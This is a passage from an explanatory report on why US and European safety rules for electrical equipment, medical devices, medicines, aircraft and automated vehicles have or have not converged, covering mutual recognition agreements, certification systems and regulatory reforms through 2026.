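The protective devices also differ. American ones for household outlets trip at about 5 milliamperes, while European ones typically trip at 30. Both are meant to cut the current before it can stop someone's heart. The American setting leaves a larger safety margin but is more likely to cause needless trips when one device protects many appliances. Americans tend to protect single outlets or circuits, whereas Europeans often use one device for several circuits. Each setting suits a particular way of wiring a house, so copying the setting alone could cause problems.

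Even if engineers agreed on a common text, no single American authority could adopt it nationwide. The NEC has no legal force until a state or local government makes it law. Some states adopt an edition statewide, often with amendments, while others leave the decision to cities and counties. Several editions are in force across the country at any time. A federal trade negotiator who promised to adopt IEC 60364 would depend on all these governments to carry out the promise.

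#### Divisions and zones

Refineries, chemical plants and other places with explosive gases are a rare test of what happens when the law permits both the American and IEC systems. The traditional American rules sort these areas into two divisions, while the IEC uses three zones.

| Explosive gas is present | US division | IEC zone |
|---|---|---|
| Continuously or for long periods | 1 | 0 |
| From time to time in normal operation | 1 | 1 |
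| Only abnormally or briefly | 2 | 2 |

The IEC's zone system requires the most heavily protected equipment only where gas is nearly always present. In the American system, Division 1 covers both those places and areas where gas appears only occasionally, so a plant may have to install more heavily protected equipment than the IEC system would require.

Since 1996 the NEC has let plant owners classify gas hazards by zone instead of by division. Some new facilities use zones, particularly those of international companies, but most American plants still use divisions. An existing plant has drawings, spare parts and trained staff for divisions, and its owner gains little by reclassifying it. Most owners have kept divisions even without a legal barrier to switching, which is stronger evidence for the installed-base explanation than any estimate of switching costs.

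Choosing zones also doesn't make European approvals valid, because equipment for American zones needs American certification and its own marking. Both the US and the EU require independent approval for equipment in explosive atmospheres, rather than letting manufacturers certify themselves, but a manufacturer may still need two approvals.

### Who vouches for an appliance

The United States and the EU disagree about whether ordinary appliances need independent approval. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, requires this approval for most electrical equipment that employers use. OSHA doesn't regulate the sale of kettles for the home, but a manufacturer that wants to sell them to offices needs the approval.

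According to OSHA's *Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratories; Supplier's Declaration of Conformity* (2010), a Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratory (NRTL), an independent certifier that OSHA has accepted, tests a sample of the product against an American standard before licensing its mark. It then inspects each factory, typically two to four times a year, to check that the products still match the sample. OSHA audits the laboratories annually. OSHA's 2008 notice of the same title counted 15 laboratories, 13 of them based in the United States.

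The EU's Low Voltage Directive, which dates from 1973, covers most equipment that runs on 50 to 1,000 volts of alternating current. It relies on self-certification. The manufacturer puts the CE marking on its product and keeps a technical file as evidence, but does not have to hire a laboratory.

For cars the roles are reversed, and the United States uses self-certification while Europe requires type approval. A general American trust in business or European trust in the state therefore can't explain both cases. OSHA's explanation is that a few large, well-known companies make cars and would pay heavily for a recall, whereas many small and sometimes obscure companies make electrical goods. That is a reasonable argument for stricter checks on appliances, but it applies equally in Europe, which lets manufacturers self-certify them.

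### The electrical annex of 1998

The United States and the European Community, the EU's predecessor in trade matters, tried to reduce the burden without changing either system. The *Agreement on Mutual Recognition between the United States and the European Community* (1998) covered recognition of certain laboratories' tests and certificates, but not of each other's rules. A European laboratory would test a kettle against American requirements, and the laboratory's mark would then be accepted in American workplaces.

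Under the electrical annex, a European government would assess a laboratory using OSHA's procedures and propose it for listing. OSHA would rely on that government for the on-site review and normally answer a complete proposal within 120 business days. Once listed, the laboratory would have NRTL status. In return, European authorities would accept reports from listed American laboratories if someone challenged a product's safety.

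The exchange was uneven. American laboratories gained little new business because most European products didn't need a laboratory's approval, while European laboratories would have gained the right to issue approvals that American employers must look for. OSHA also had to trust foreign officials with a task it normally performed itself.

The EU suspended its side of the annex in January 2003. According to the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 21 January 2003 suspending the Community obligations* (2003), the United States had not followed the agreed procedures for recognizing European laboratories. The Council also complained that OSHA lacked the legal authority to rely on European on-site assessments. The negotiators had apparently foreseen this problem, since the annex committed OSHA only to "consider" the regulatory and legislative changes it would need.

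The same agreement's annex on electromagnetic compatibility, which concerns whether equipment causes or suffers from radio interference, worked much better. Orgalim (2023), which represents European technology manufacturers, counts more than 60 laboratories in the EU that the US Federal Communications Commission recognizes as a result. The same governments signed both annexes, so general mistrust between them doesn't explain well why the electrical one failed. A regulator probably finds it easier to delegate tests for radio interference than tests meant to prevent electrocution, and the two American agencies had different legal powers.

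### Why OSHA refused manufacturers' declarations

In 2007 the European Commission proposed that OSHA accept manufacturers' own declarations for electrical equipment. An American trade association for information technology companies had already requested this for its members' products, and OSHA had turned it down for lack of evidence. OSHA consulted the public again in 2008, received 74 comments and rejected the Commission's proposal in December 2010.

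OSHA needs substantial evidence before it can change a safety standard, and the new standard must give workers a "high degree" of protection. Commenters on both sides agreed that no data could separate the safety record of independently approved equipment from that of other equipment. OSHA compared the available 2005 figures on injuries that kept people off work for about three days or more.

| Injuries per 100,000 workers | US | EU |
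|---|---|---|
| Electrical injuries linked to equipment | 0.46 | 0.87 |
| All injuries from contact with electricity | 1.76 | 3.01 |

OSHA admitted that the two sides collected these figures differently and that neither set measured injuries from products that broke the rules. Mains voltage is also about twice as high in Europe as in the US, which makes a shock more dangerous no matter who certified the appliance. The comparison is therefore weak evidence against declarations, but it doesn't support the Commission's claim that Europeans were at least as safe.

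European market checks gave OSHA better evidence. Authorities in 15 countries had examined 226 portable lamps, and 162 failed at least one technical requirement. Seventy-four, or about a third, had serious hazards, though OSHA wrote at one point that nearly half did. In a similar check of 210 extension cords, only one in six fully complied, and the authorities considered 58 percent unsafe enough to justify a sales ban or recall.

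The Commission objected that inspectors had chosen these products because they expected problems. The results therefore can't be used to estimate how many European appliances are unsafe, but they show that a system of declarations can let many dangerous products reach the shops, which was OSHA's main concern.

UL, the best-known American testing laboratory, reported that 31 percent of appliances and 45 percent of lighting products failed when manufacturers first submitted them. The Commission replied that these were prototypes, and that a responsible manufacturer would find and correct the same faults itself. OSHA answered that nobody had shown that manufacturers do this as well as independent laboratories. UL earns money from compulsory testing, so it had an interest in the outcome.

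OSHA was also short of powers and money. It can penalize employers but can't order a manufacturer to recall a product. Its whole budget was $558 million, and it estimated that policing declarations would cost about $360 million a year, compared with $1 million for running the laboratory programme. But the $1 million leaves out what manufacturers pay the laboratories. BusinessEurope's *Response to the Request for Information* (2009) gives the example of a new model of high-end television, for which a manufacturer might pay up to €25,000. That adds €2.50 to each set if the company sells 10,000 of them, but €50 if it sells only 500.

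BusinessEurope, a confederation of employers' federations, argued in the same response that independent certification does little against dishonest sellers. About half of the 418 products that European authorities reported under the directive in 2005 carried an independent laboratory's mark, and the mark was often counterfeit. The only death it could trace to a non-compliant product involved a steam iron in Greece that the manufacturer had changed during production, after a third party certified it. OSHA saw the case as support for independent certification, because regular factory inspections are meant to catch such changes.

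BusinessEurope conceded that it had no statistics linking accidents to non-compliance, so the outcome depended largely on which side had to prove its case. OSHA asked the Europeans to prove that declarations were safe enough. If Europe had been considering compulsory laboratory tests, the same lack of data would have made it equally hard to show that the tests were worth the cost.

American industry was divided. Hewlett-Packard and other technology companies wanted to use supplier's declarations of conformity, while the National Electrical Manufacturers Association supported independent testing, as EC&M's *NEMA Position on SDoC Endorsed by OSHA* reported. Some manufacturers may have liked a rule that foreign competitors found harder to meet. OSHA denied that the rule was a trade barrier, because it applied to American and foreign goods alike. But the burden may be unequal if most of the laboratories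 are close to American factories and far from European ones.

### What Europe asked for next

In late November 2019 the Commission made a more modest proposal, which in effect returned to the idea behind the 1998 annex. BDI's *EU Proposal to the United States on an Agreement on Conformity Assessments* explains that laboratories on each side would be able to certify products to the other side's rules. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *The Commission publishes its proposal for an agreement on conformity assessment* notes that the proposal focused particularly on machinery and electrical equipment.

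Orgalim was still asking for such an agreement in 2023. It found that only 3 of about 160 EU bodies that assess machinery were also NRTLs, and that no laboratory based in the United States had the corresponding European status. Exporters who used the few NRTLs in Europe could wait up to nine months. Orgalim also estimated that making a European machine for the American market costs 5 to 18 percent more, but several barriers contribute to this extra cost, so a new agreement would remove only part of it.

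Recognition by OSHA would still leave some problems. Local American officials sometimes accept one OSHA-recognized laboratory's mark and reject another's. ZVEI (2023), the German electrical industry's association, adds that laboratories may retest a component that a competitor has already certified. Orgalim wants a single common mark and federal guidance that local officials should treat all recognized laboratories equally.

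In August 2025 the United States and the European Union promised to make conformity assessment easier in "additional industrial sectors", but the European Commission's *Joint statement United States European Union framework agreement* (2025) does not specify which ones. The following month the WTO (2025) circulated a proposal by OSHA to update the list of test standards for its laboratories, which suggests that the American system was continuing much as before.

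### Sharing test reports

Manufacturers can already avoid some duplicate testing through the IECEE, the IEC's system for testing and certifying electrical equipment. Under its CB scheme, a participating laboratory tests a product against an IEC standard and writes a report in a common format. The manufacturer can then take the report to a certification body in another country and apply for that country's mark.

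OSHA lets NRTLs use these reports with its approval but doesn't require them to. The American laboratory remains responsible for the certification decision and for the factory inspections. OSHA does not accept certificates from the IECEE's more ambitious scheme, which would replace the American laboratory's certification as well.

A compromise proposed in the 2008 consultation also failed over factory inspections. A technology industry group suggested that an NRTL or a CB laboratory could test the product and the manufacturer could then certify it. OSHA objected that nobody independent would check whether later units matched the one tested. It was prepared to accept foreign test data, but insisted on ongoing outside inspection.

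The CB scheme avoids the most repeat testing when countries use nearly the same standard. For information technology equipment, for example, American laboratories used UL 60950, a national version of IEC 60950. But countries can add national deviations, which are changes to the international text, and a product has to meet the deviations of every country where the manufacturer wants approval. Some deviations reflect a different supply voltage, plug or wiring practice, while others come from national law or a different view of a hazard.

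Suppose a full set of tests on a kettle costs €10,000, and a second country's national deviations require repeating a quarter of them. A shared report then saves €7,500. The company still pays €2,500 for the repeated tests, plus the cost of the second approval and, in the United States, of continuing factory inspections. If the deviations affect the kettle's wiring or heating element, the company may also need a second design.

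## Why does a medical device still need separate approvals?

A hip implant doesn't have to fit local sockets or roads, so a manufacturer can usually sell the same design in the United States and the European Union. American and European authorities also rely on many of the same laboratory tests. Under one ISO standard, for example, a machine loads the stem of the implant millions of times to see whether it breaks. The manufacturer still needs one approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and another from a notified body, a private organization that an EU member state designates to assess products under EU law. Most of the extra cost of selling in both markets therefore comes from evidence and approvals rather than a second design.

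The US and EU systems began for different reasons. In 1976, Congress gave the FDA power to review devices before sale, after a contraceptive called the Dalkon Shield had injured many women. The EU's first device directives, which manufacturers had asked for, date from 1990 and were part of building a single market. A notified body's certificate is valid in every member state, so European governments already recognize device approvals from one another's territory.

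### One hip implant, two systems

The FDA sorts devices into three risk classes. Most conventional hip implants, such as a metal ball in a plastic-lined socket, belong to the middle one and reach the market through a route called 510(k). The manufacturer has to show that its implant is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, which may be a competitor's. Both must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise new kinds of safety questions. Manufacturers can often show this with laboratory tests alone.

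A hip implant in the highest-risk class, such as a metal-on-metal implant, needs premarket approval. To get it, the manufacturer must provide reasonable assurance, usually from a clinical trial, that the implant itself is safe and effective.

EU law sorts medical devices into four classes and puts every total hip replacement in the highest. A notified body audits the manufacturer's quality system and examines its technical file, including the clinical evidence. The manufacturer normally has to run a clinical study unless the new implant closely resembles one it already sells. It can rely on a competitor's data only if a contract gives it continuing access to the competitor's technical file, and few competitors would sign such a contract.

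| | FDA, 510(k) | FDA, premarket approval | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | FDA staff | FDA staff | Notified body |
| Typical hip | Metal on plastic | Metal on metal | Any total hip |
| Risk class | Middle of three | Highest of three | Highest of four |
| Main question | Is it equivalent to a device on sale? | Is it safe and effective? | Does it meet the EU's safety and performance requirements? |
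| New clinical study | Often unnecessary | Normally | Normally, with exceptions |
| Expiry | None | None | Five years at most |

An ordinary hip implant can face a stricter review in Europe than in the United States. The manufacturer also has to make a different case in each application. A comparison with a competitor's implant may satisfy the FDA but not a European notified body, and a European certificate doesn't show that the implant is similar to one on the American market.

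Both the European and American systems have let bad hip implants onto the market. DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, sold a metal-on-metal implant called the ASR in Europe with a notified body's approval. In 2005 the FDA cleared a version for total hip replacement without requiring a clinical trial. It did so through the 510(k) pathway, which was still open to metal-on-metal hips. DePuy recalled the ASR in 2010, after British records showed that about one patient in eight needed another operation within five years. About 93,000 people had received one. A related version, which capped the natural ball of the joint instead of replacing it, needed full premarket approval in the United States and never went on sale there.

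No trial before sale can answer every question about a hip implant. If 300 patients take part and none has a particular failure, the true failure rate could still be around 1 percent, because the upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval is roughly 3 divided by the number of patients. A trial that measured 15 years of wear would keep the implant from patients for that long. Regulators have to leave some risks for monitoring after sale, and American and European lawmakers have made different choices about which ones.

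### Were devices approved first in Europe less safe?

Companies used to bring many new devices to Europe first. *Contrasting clinical evidence for market authorisation of cardio-vascular devices* (Wild, Erdös and Zechmeister, 2014) examined ten heart and blood vessel treatments involving 27 devices that had recently gained European approval. Only seven of the devices had American approval, which came three to seven years later. Notified bodies did not publish the clinical data behind their decisions, so the researchers had to use Austria's assessments of whether to pay for the treatments.

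*Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes* (2016) is the best-known comparison of safety. Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues searched for later safety alerts and recalls for 309 new heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices approved in Europe between 2005 and 2010. The United States had also approved 206 of these devices, and 63 percent of those 206 were approved in Europe first.

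| Approved first in | Devices | With an alert or recall |
|---|---|---|
| EU, including those never approved in the US | 232 | 62 (27%) |
| US | 77 | 11 (14%) |

After adjusting for differences between the devices, Hwang and colleagues estimated that those approved first in Europe had 2.9 times the rate of alerts and recalls. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 1.4 to 6.2, so the direction of the difference is much clearer than its size.

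The cause of the difference is less clear. Of the 232 devices in the first row, 103 had no American approval, and the FDA might have refused some of them. The other 129 eventually passed both systems. The trade magazine 24x7 reasonably asked why such a device should be worse because Europe had approved it first. Companies with weaker evidence may have chosen to start in Europe, or Europeans may have received early versions whose faults the manufacturers corrected before applying to the FDA. Only the second explanation would mean that early approval itself exposed patients to more faults.

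Recalls are also an imperfect measure of harm, since one recall may concern a misprinted label and another a broken implant. The systematic review *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States* describes how little information was available in Europe. Researchers had asked the manufacturers of 192 devices named in British safety alerts for information such as the clinical data behind the approval, and only four manufacturers supplied it.

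Premarket approval, the tougher American route, does not always have a better record than 510(k) clearance. Studies differ on which is followed by more recalls, according to the *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices*. Europe was not always faster at approving devices, either. The journal blog OrthoBuzz (2016) pointed out that the FDA's approval times for orthopaedic devices in the Hwang study were shorter than the European ones, probably because so many of these devices use 510(k).

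European patients may also have gained less from early approval than the dates suggest. In TCTMD's *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts*, one of the study's researchers said that European doctors seemed to wait for American trial results before recommending a new device. If so, Europe was benefiting from evidence that American law required companies to collect. But doctors often had no published results to consult, since only 37 of the 75 devices that Hwang and colleagues considered major innovations had published results from their main trials.

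The study is fairly good evidence that being first to approve a device carried a risk under the old European rules, but it can't be used to judge the stricter rules the EU adopted a year after the study was published.

### The Task Force and the 1998 device annex

Regulators began trying to bring the systems closer in 1992, when authorities and manufacturers from Australia, Canada, the European Community, Japan and the United States founded the Global Harmonization Task Force. It published guidance on topics such as risk classes, safety principles and the contents of a technical file, but members did not have to adopt it. In 2011 the regulators created the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, in which manufacturers are no longer full partners. The Forum had replaced the Task Force by 2012 (Mathieu and Williams-Jones, 2016, *Examining the National Regulatory Environment of Medical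 Devices*).

The guidance made files easier to reuse. A manufacturer of hip implants can put its fatigue tests and material data in nearly the same chapters for several authorities. But it still has to argue for equivalence in one file and for compliance with European requirements in another, because these differences come from legislation that neither the Task Force nor the Forum could change.

In 1998 the United States and the European Community tried a more direct approach by including an annex on medical devices in the *Agreement on Mutual Recognition*, which also contained the failed electrical annex. Under it, a European body would assess a manufacturer against American requirements and send its report to the FDA, and American bodies would do the reverse.

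The annex covered quality-system audits for all devices, but product evaluations only for selected low- to medium-risk devices. The importing authority also kept the final decision. Under the rule implementing the agreement, it "may normally endorse" a foreign report (FDA, 1998). A manufacturer of a high-risk implant could at best have avoided a duplicate factory audit.

Even this limited exchange never became fully operational. Each side first had to list a substantial number of assessment bodies that had completed a three-year programme of training and joint audits. When the three years ended in December 2001, neither side was ready to list any, and they extended the programme by 24 months.

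The FDA's *The US/EU Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2002), a joint progress report with the European Commission, shows how slowly the agreement was put into practice. Over one year, the FDA confirmed that two European bodies, one British and one German, met its criteria. It carried out six joint audits with European auditors, and the British body did two inspections on its own. In November 2002, the FDA was still asking the American bodies for basic information about their staff and legal status.

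Each organization had to earn trust separately, and each auditor had to learn a second set of legal requirements. The benefit was small because manufacturers still needed both approvals. The progress report contains no claim that either government blocked the annex, and a shortage of qualified bodies explains the record better than a deliberate attempt to protect local manufacturers.

Consumer groups opposed the annex for another reason. In its *Briefing Paper on Mutual Recognition Agreements* (2001), the Trans Atlantic Consumer Dialogue argued that the annex handed domestic regulators' duties to private organizations in another country, and that looser oversight would help companies evade the rules. The objection was weaker in the FDA's case, since the FDA could reject a report, but the warning about private assessors seemed more justified after 2010.

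### The PIP scandal and Europe's new rules

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold silicone breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women around the world. A German notified body, TÜV Rheinland, had certified its quality system and design file. For years PIP filled most of its implants with cheap industrial silicone while recording that it used the approved gel. French inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons had reported unusually many ruptures, and a French court later sent the founder to prison.

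The FDA had never approved PIP's silicone implants. In 2000 it inspected PIP's French factory because the company wanted to sell saline-filled implants in the United States, and sent the company a warning letter about serious manufacturing faults. PIP kept selling implants in Europe for another ten years.

Reviewing a design file can't reveal that a manufacturer is secretly using a different filling. The French breast implant maker PIP knew when the auditors were coming and could hide the industrial silicone before they arrived. More surprise visits and product tests would have been the obvious remedy, but in 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty under the old directive to carry them out. They did have to act on evidence that something was wrong.

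The EU went much further. In 2017 it adopted the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), together with a regulation for diagnostic tests such as blood tests. Besides surprise audits, the MDR requires more clinical evidence, stricter supervision of notified bodies and closer monitoring after sale. Lawmakers were responding to PIP and to failures of metal-on-metal hip implants. Devices already on the market had to qualify again under the new rules.

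The scandal changed European law but not American law, because American women had not received the silicone implants. Some of the changes brought the EU closer to the FDA's demand for clinical trials, but the EU wrote its own requirements and kept its private assessors. After a scandal at home, a government is under pressure to fix its own system quickly and can't easily wait for countries to agree on a common text.

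The MDR also shows that switching rules can be very expensive even when manufacturers don't have to change their products. Notified bodies had to apply for new designations before they could assess manufacturers under the new rules. Only about 20 had been designated when the MDR began to apply in May 2021, a year late because of the pandemic. That was far fewer than under the old directives, and thousands of manufacturers needed their files reviewed at about the same time.

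RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, reported that the EU repeatedly extended its deadlines to avoid shortages and give notified bodies and manufacturers time to catch up. The last extension lets some older devices stay on sale under their old certificates until the end of 2028. The EU lacked people able to judge clinical evidence, and that workforce takes years to rebuild. If the United States and the EU adopted one approval system, at least one of them would face the same problem.

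### Why audits came together first

Regulators have made more progress in aligning their rules on how manufacturers manage quality. ISO 13485 is an international standard for device manufacturers' quality management systems, including how they control designs, check suppliers and handle complaints. Europe and several other jurisdictions already relied on it when the FDA decided to replace most of its own quality requirements with the 2016 edition. The FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* (2026) took effect on 2 February 2026, after a two-year transition.

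The change was fairly easy because the old American requirements were "substantially similar", according to the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory's *Harmony and Me*. The FDA added some requirements of its own and still carries out inspections, so an ISO 13485 certificate does not replace them. American law also refers specifically to the 2016 edition, so if ISO publishes a new one, the FDA will have to amend its regulation or the two texts will differ again.

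Authorities in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States share factory audits through the Medical Device Single Audit Program, which became fully operational in 2017. An auditing organization they have approved audits a factory against ISO 13485 and each country's additional requirements, then writes one report for all of them. Canada has required these audits for most devices since 2019. The FDA accepts the reports in place of its routine inspections, but not when it suspects a particular problem or needs an inspection for premarket approval. The EU takes part only as an observer.

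If each of the five authorities audited a factory separately for five days, the audits would take 25 days. If three-quarters of each audit checked the same requirements, a combined audit would take 10 days, with 3.75 days for the shared requirements and 1.25 days for each country's own. The manufacturer would save 15 days of audits, and no authority would have to change how safe it requires a hip implant to be.

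Approving a device requires more judgment from regulators than auditing its manufacturer. Ignoring complaints is a fault in almost any jurisdiction, but two competent reviewers can read the same hip implant trial and disagree about whether the benefits justify the risks. Part of that disagreement is about how much risk patients should accept, which lawmakers have settled differently in each jurisdiction. The FDA also can't delegate a premarket approval to a foreign authority unless Congress changes the law.

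Mistakes in an audit are also easier to correct than mistakes in a device approval. An authority that distrusts an audit report can send its own inspectors the following month. If it accepted a foreign approval for a hip implant that proved faulty, removing the implants would mean operating again on thousands of patients, and the authority would have to answer for its decision.

The failed device annex also covered audits, but auditors from one side had to learn the other side's separate quality rules, and each side relied on the other's authorities to choose suitable bodies. The later programme began with a shared standard, and the participating authorities approve and supervise the auditing organizations together. These differences probably made its reports easier to trust.

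The PIP breast implant scandal is the obvious reason to be cautious about shared audits. A shared audit saves money by removing repeated checks, but one of those checks might have caught a problem the others missed. Authorities can reduce this risk by keeping the right to inspect without notice, as the FDA does.

### Europe and Britain in late 2026

On 16 December 2025 the European Commission proposed simplifying the MDR and its sister regulation on diagnostic tests. *Medical devices* (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, reports that an evaluation had found the rules caused needless costs and administrative bottlenecks. The proposal's main points include changes to risk classes and clinical evidence and a smaller role for notified bodies, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2025). *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform* (Trevino) explains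 that certificates would no longer expire after a fixed five years and that breakthrough devices would have special routes.

The proposal is not yet law. Parliament's public health committee adopted its position in early December 2026, largely keeping the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that the full Parliament would vote that month. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, must then agree on a final text.

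The proposal would remove some practical differences between the European and American systems, such as the automatic expiry of European certificates. But notified bodies would still make the decisions in Europe, so an American approval would not allow a hip implant to be sold there.

Britain is moving towards recognising EU approvals instead. Since leaving the EU, it has had its own approval mark, UKCA, but has also temporarily accepted devices with the EU's CE mark. On 21 October 2026 the government said it would accept devices that comply with current EU regulations indefinitely. More than 90 percent of devices registered for use in Britain carry the CE mark. Healthcare Today's *Government confirms indefinite recognition of CE-marked medical devices* (2026) reports that industry welcomed the decision. Parliament still has to approve the legislation.

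Of 1,056 responses to the UK government's consultation, 608 supported indefinite recognition of CE marks for all the devices it covered, 335 opposed it, and 102 preferred a narrower version. But EconoTimes' *UK Plans Indefinite Recognition for Eligible CE-Marked Medical Devices* (2026) reported that seven of the nine patient groups that replied were opposed. They were worried about safety and about who would be accountable without a separate British review. Part of the government's answer is that manufacturers would still have to register their devices and monitor them after sale, and that a country that rejected CE marks would have to review most of its medical devices again.

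The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), Britain's regulator, also wants to rely on approvals from the United States, Canada and Australia. It said this route would cover hip implants and other devices cleared through 510(k), as well as those with full premarket approval, and would open from 2027. A later estimate, in *Draft Medical Devices (amendment) Regulations 2026* (Trotter and Read, 2026), is mid-2028. *Update to the medical devices regulatory regime*, by the law firm Hill Dickinson, notes that the draft rules let the MHRA set conditions. An FDA clearance would therefore not guarantee entry.

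This is one-way recognition, like South Korea's acceptance of American-standard cars, and it is especially useful to a smaller market. The MHRA also argues that avoiding repeat assessments would free its staff to focus on more innovative products.

### Does harmonization lead to the strictest rule?

The economist Robert Higgs warned businesses that harmonization was a "Faustian" bargain. Based on the history of American device regulation, he expected it to raise requirements at least to the highest level any country had reached. A plausible reason is that a regulator who approves a dangerous hip implant can expect a scandal, while patients harmed by the late arrival of a good one may never know the delay was to blame. In negotiations, each authority may therefore find it safer to accept another's extra requirement than to give up its own.

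A company that already sells in every market would lose little from a common rule set at the strictest level. Suppose country A requires four units of evidence and country B requires seven, including A's four. A company that sells in both already collects seven, and a common rule of seven would save it a second review. Companies that sell only in A would have to collect three more units, and patients there would have to wait longer or pay more.

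Recognizing other countries' approvals has the opposite effect. If country C accepts approvals from both A and B, a company can enter C with only four units of evidence. Britain's plans are closer to this arrangement than to the one Higgs feared, which is why the patient groups objected. The consumer groups in TACD had also expected mutual recognition to weaken oversight.

The evidence gives limited support to Higgs's prediction. Europe tightened its requirements sharply in 2017, but mainly because of domestic scandals, and the Commission is now trying to reduce them without any agreement with the United States. The FDA did harmonize when it adopted ISO 13485, but this changed the substance of American requirements fairly little. Higgs's prediction fits Britain's approval route better. British law is still based on the EU's old directives, and the draft reforms would bring it close to the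 current MDR, according to Hogan Lovells, another law firm. Britain would then adopt the stricter European rules just as the EU relaxes them, although manufacturers could avoid the British route by using a CE mark.

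## Where did safety rules converge, and what was different there?

Explaining why harmonization failed in cars, electrical goods and medical devices requires a comparison with fields where it succeeded. A proposed cause deserves more weight if it is present in the failures and missing from the successes. National regulators guarded their own decisions in all three failures, but national regulators also decide on medicines and aircraft, where common rules have gone much further.

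Safety rules for medicines and aircraft have had decades to converge. Automated driving is a newer and less certain case. In June 2026, governments adopted common rules for self-driving cars in the same UN forum that had left many differences across jurisdictions in the rules for ordinary cars.

### Medicines: one file, several decisions

The United States, Europe and Japan tightened controls on medicines after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children around 1960. By the 1980s, all three required companies to prove that a new medicine was safe and effective before selling it. Their requirements were similar but differed in details, such as how long an animal study should last, so companies repeated expensive work.

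In 1990 regulators and industry associations from the three regions founded what is now the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). It publishes guidelines on how to test medicines. Industry experts help draft them, but only regulators adopt the final text, and each regulator then puts it into effect in its own jurisdiction.

The FDA had generally asked for twelve-month toxicity studies in dogs and other non-rodents, while Europe accepted six-month studies. In 1998 ICH settled on nine months for most medicines. The EU continued to accept six-month studies, but a company selling in both markets could now usually run a single nine-month study.

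In 2000 ICH also agreed on the Common Technical Document, a standard layout for drug applications. One part describes how the company makes the drug, another contains the animal studies and a third the clinical trials, with summaries in front. The company can send these parts to all three authorities almost unchanged. Only the opening part, which holds application forms, proposed labels and other local documents, is meant to differ.

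Drug regulators accept the same trial data, but each still makes its own decision rather than recognizing another's approval. In June 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, because it removed protein deposits from the brain. That December the European Medicines Agency's expert committee considered the same main trials and recommended refusal. Sharing trial data still saves a lot of money, since trials cost far more than a second application.

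The sociologists John Abraham and Tim Reed argued in 2002 that ICH had loosened toxicology standards and presented this as scientific progress. Companies do gain when regulators drop a test, and patients weren't represented among ICH's founders. But regulators may have learned little from some of the old tests, so requiring fewer tests doesn't prove that patients are less safe.

Inspections of medicine factories converged later. The 1998 agreement between the United States and the European Community included an annex on them, which stalled like the one on medical devices. In 2012 Congress gave the FDA clear authority to rely on capable foreign inspectorates. The two sides rewrote the annex in 2017, and by July 2019 the FDA had recognized the inspectorates of every EU member state. The governments and factories were much the same as in 1998, but the FDA's legal powers had changed, and it had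 spent years observing how the EU audits its own inspectorates.

### Aircraft: relying on another authority's findings

An airliner may land in three countries in a day, and it can't carry different safety equipment for each. Under Article 33 of the Chicago Convention, which 52 governments signed in 1944, a country must recognize a visiting aircraft's airworthiness certificate if the country of registration applies standards at least as high as the international minimum. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets that minimum, and governments may depart from its standards but must notify ICAO of the differences.

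Article 33 lets an American airline's Boeing land in Paris, but it doesn't oblige European authorities to accept a new Boeing design for their own airlines. The design needs a separate approval called a type certificate. Under an agreement that took effect in 2011, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rely on much of each other's work. The FAA certifies a new Boeing design first. EASA then focuses its review on agreed matters, such as new technology or differences between the two sets of rules, before issuing its own certificate. Each agency accepts many minor design changes approved by the other without a second review.

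Similar rules made this easier. European authorities had based their common code for large aircraft on the American one in the 1970s, when American manufacturers dominated the market. Both sides also approve designs before sale, and both have a large manufacturer that needs the other's market.

The Boeing 737 MAX showed the risk of relying on another authority. EASA approved the aircraft within weeks of the FAA. Two of them crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Boeing employees had done much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf, and investigators found that the FAA had an incomplete picture of the final software.

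Aviation authorities normally follow the one that certified the design, which for the Boeing 737 MAX was the FAA. But China grounded the MAX the day after the second crash, and EASA grounded it the next day, one day before the FAA did. EASA then did its own review and let the aircraft return about ten weeks after the FAA had. EASA has since examined new Boeing designs more closely.

The agreement survived, probably because it had never required regulators to accept each other's decisions blindly. EASA could ground the aircraft at once and ask for more evidence before letting it fly again. No regulator can do the same with a faulty hip implant that is already in a patient.

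### How the automated driving rules work

An automated driving system does all the steering, braking and signalling while it is switched on. Track tests cannot show whether such a system is safe enough. Suppose human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles. By the same rule of three that applies to hip implant trials, a system would have to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95 percent confidence that its rate is no higher. Kalra and Paddock made a similar calculation in *Driving to Safety* (2016). A major software update could make that result outdated.

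The UN rules therefore look at how the manufacturer reached its conclusion that the system is safe. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) and Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, describe the main requirements of the draft:

- A safety management system covers development, production and use. Auditors check that the company has working procedures for finding and correcting hazards.
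- The manufacturer tests the system in simulations, on tracks and on public roads. It has to show that its simulations are realistic enough for authorities to rely on.
- A safety case sets out claims, arguments and evidence that the system poses no "unreasonable risk".
- After sale, the manufacturer monitors the vehicles, reports safety problems to the authorities and uses what it learns to correct the system. A recorder in each vehicle stores the relevant data.

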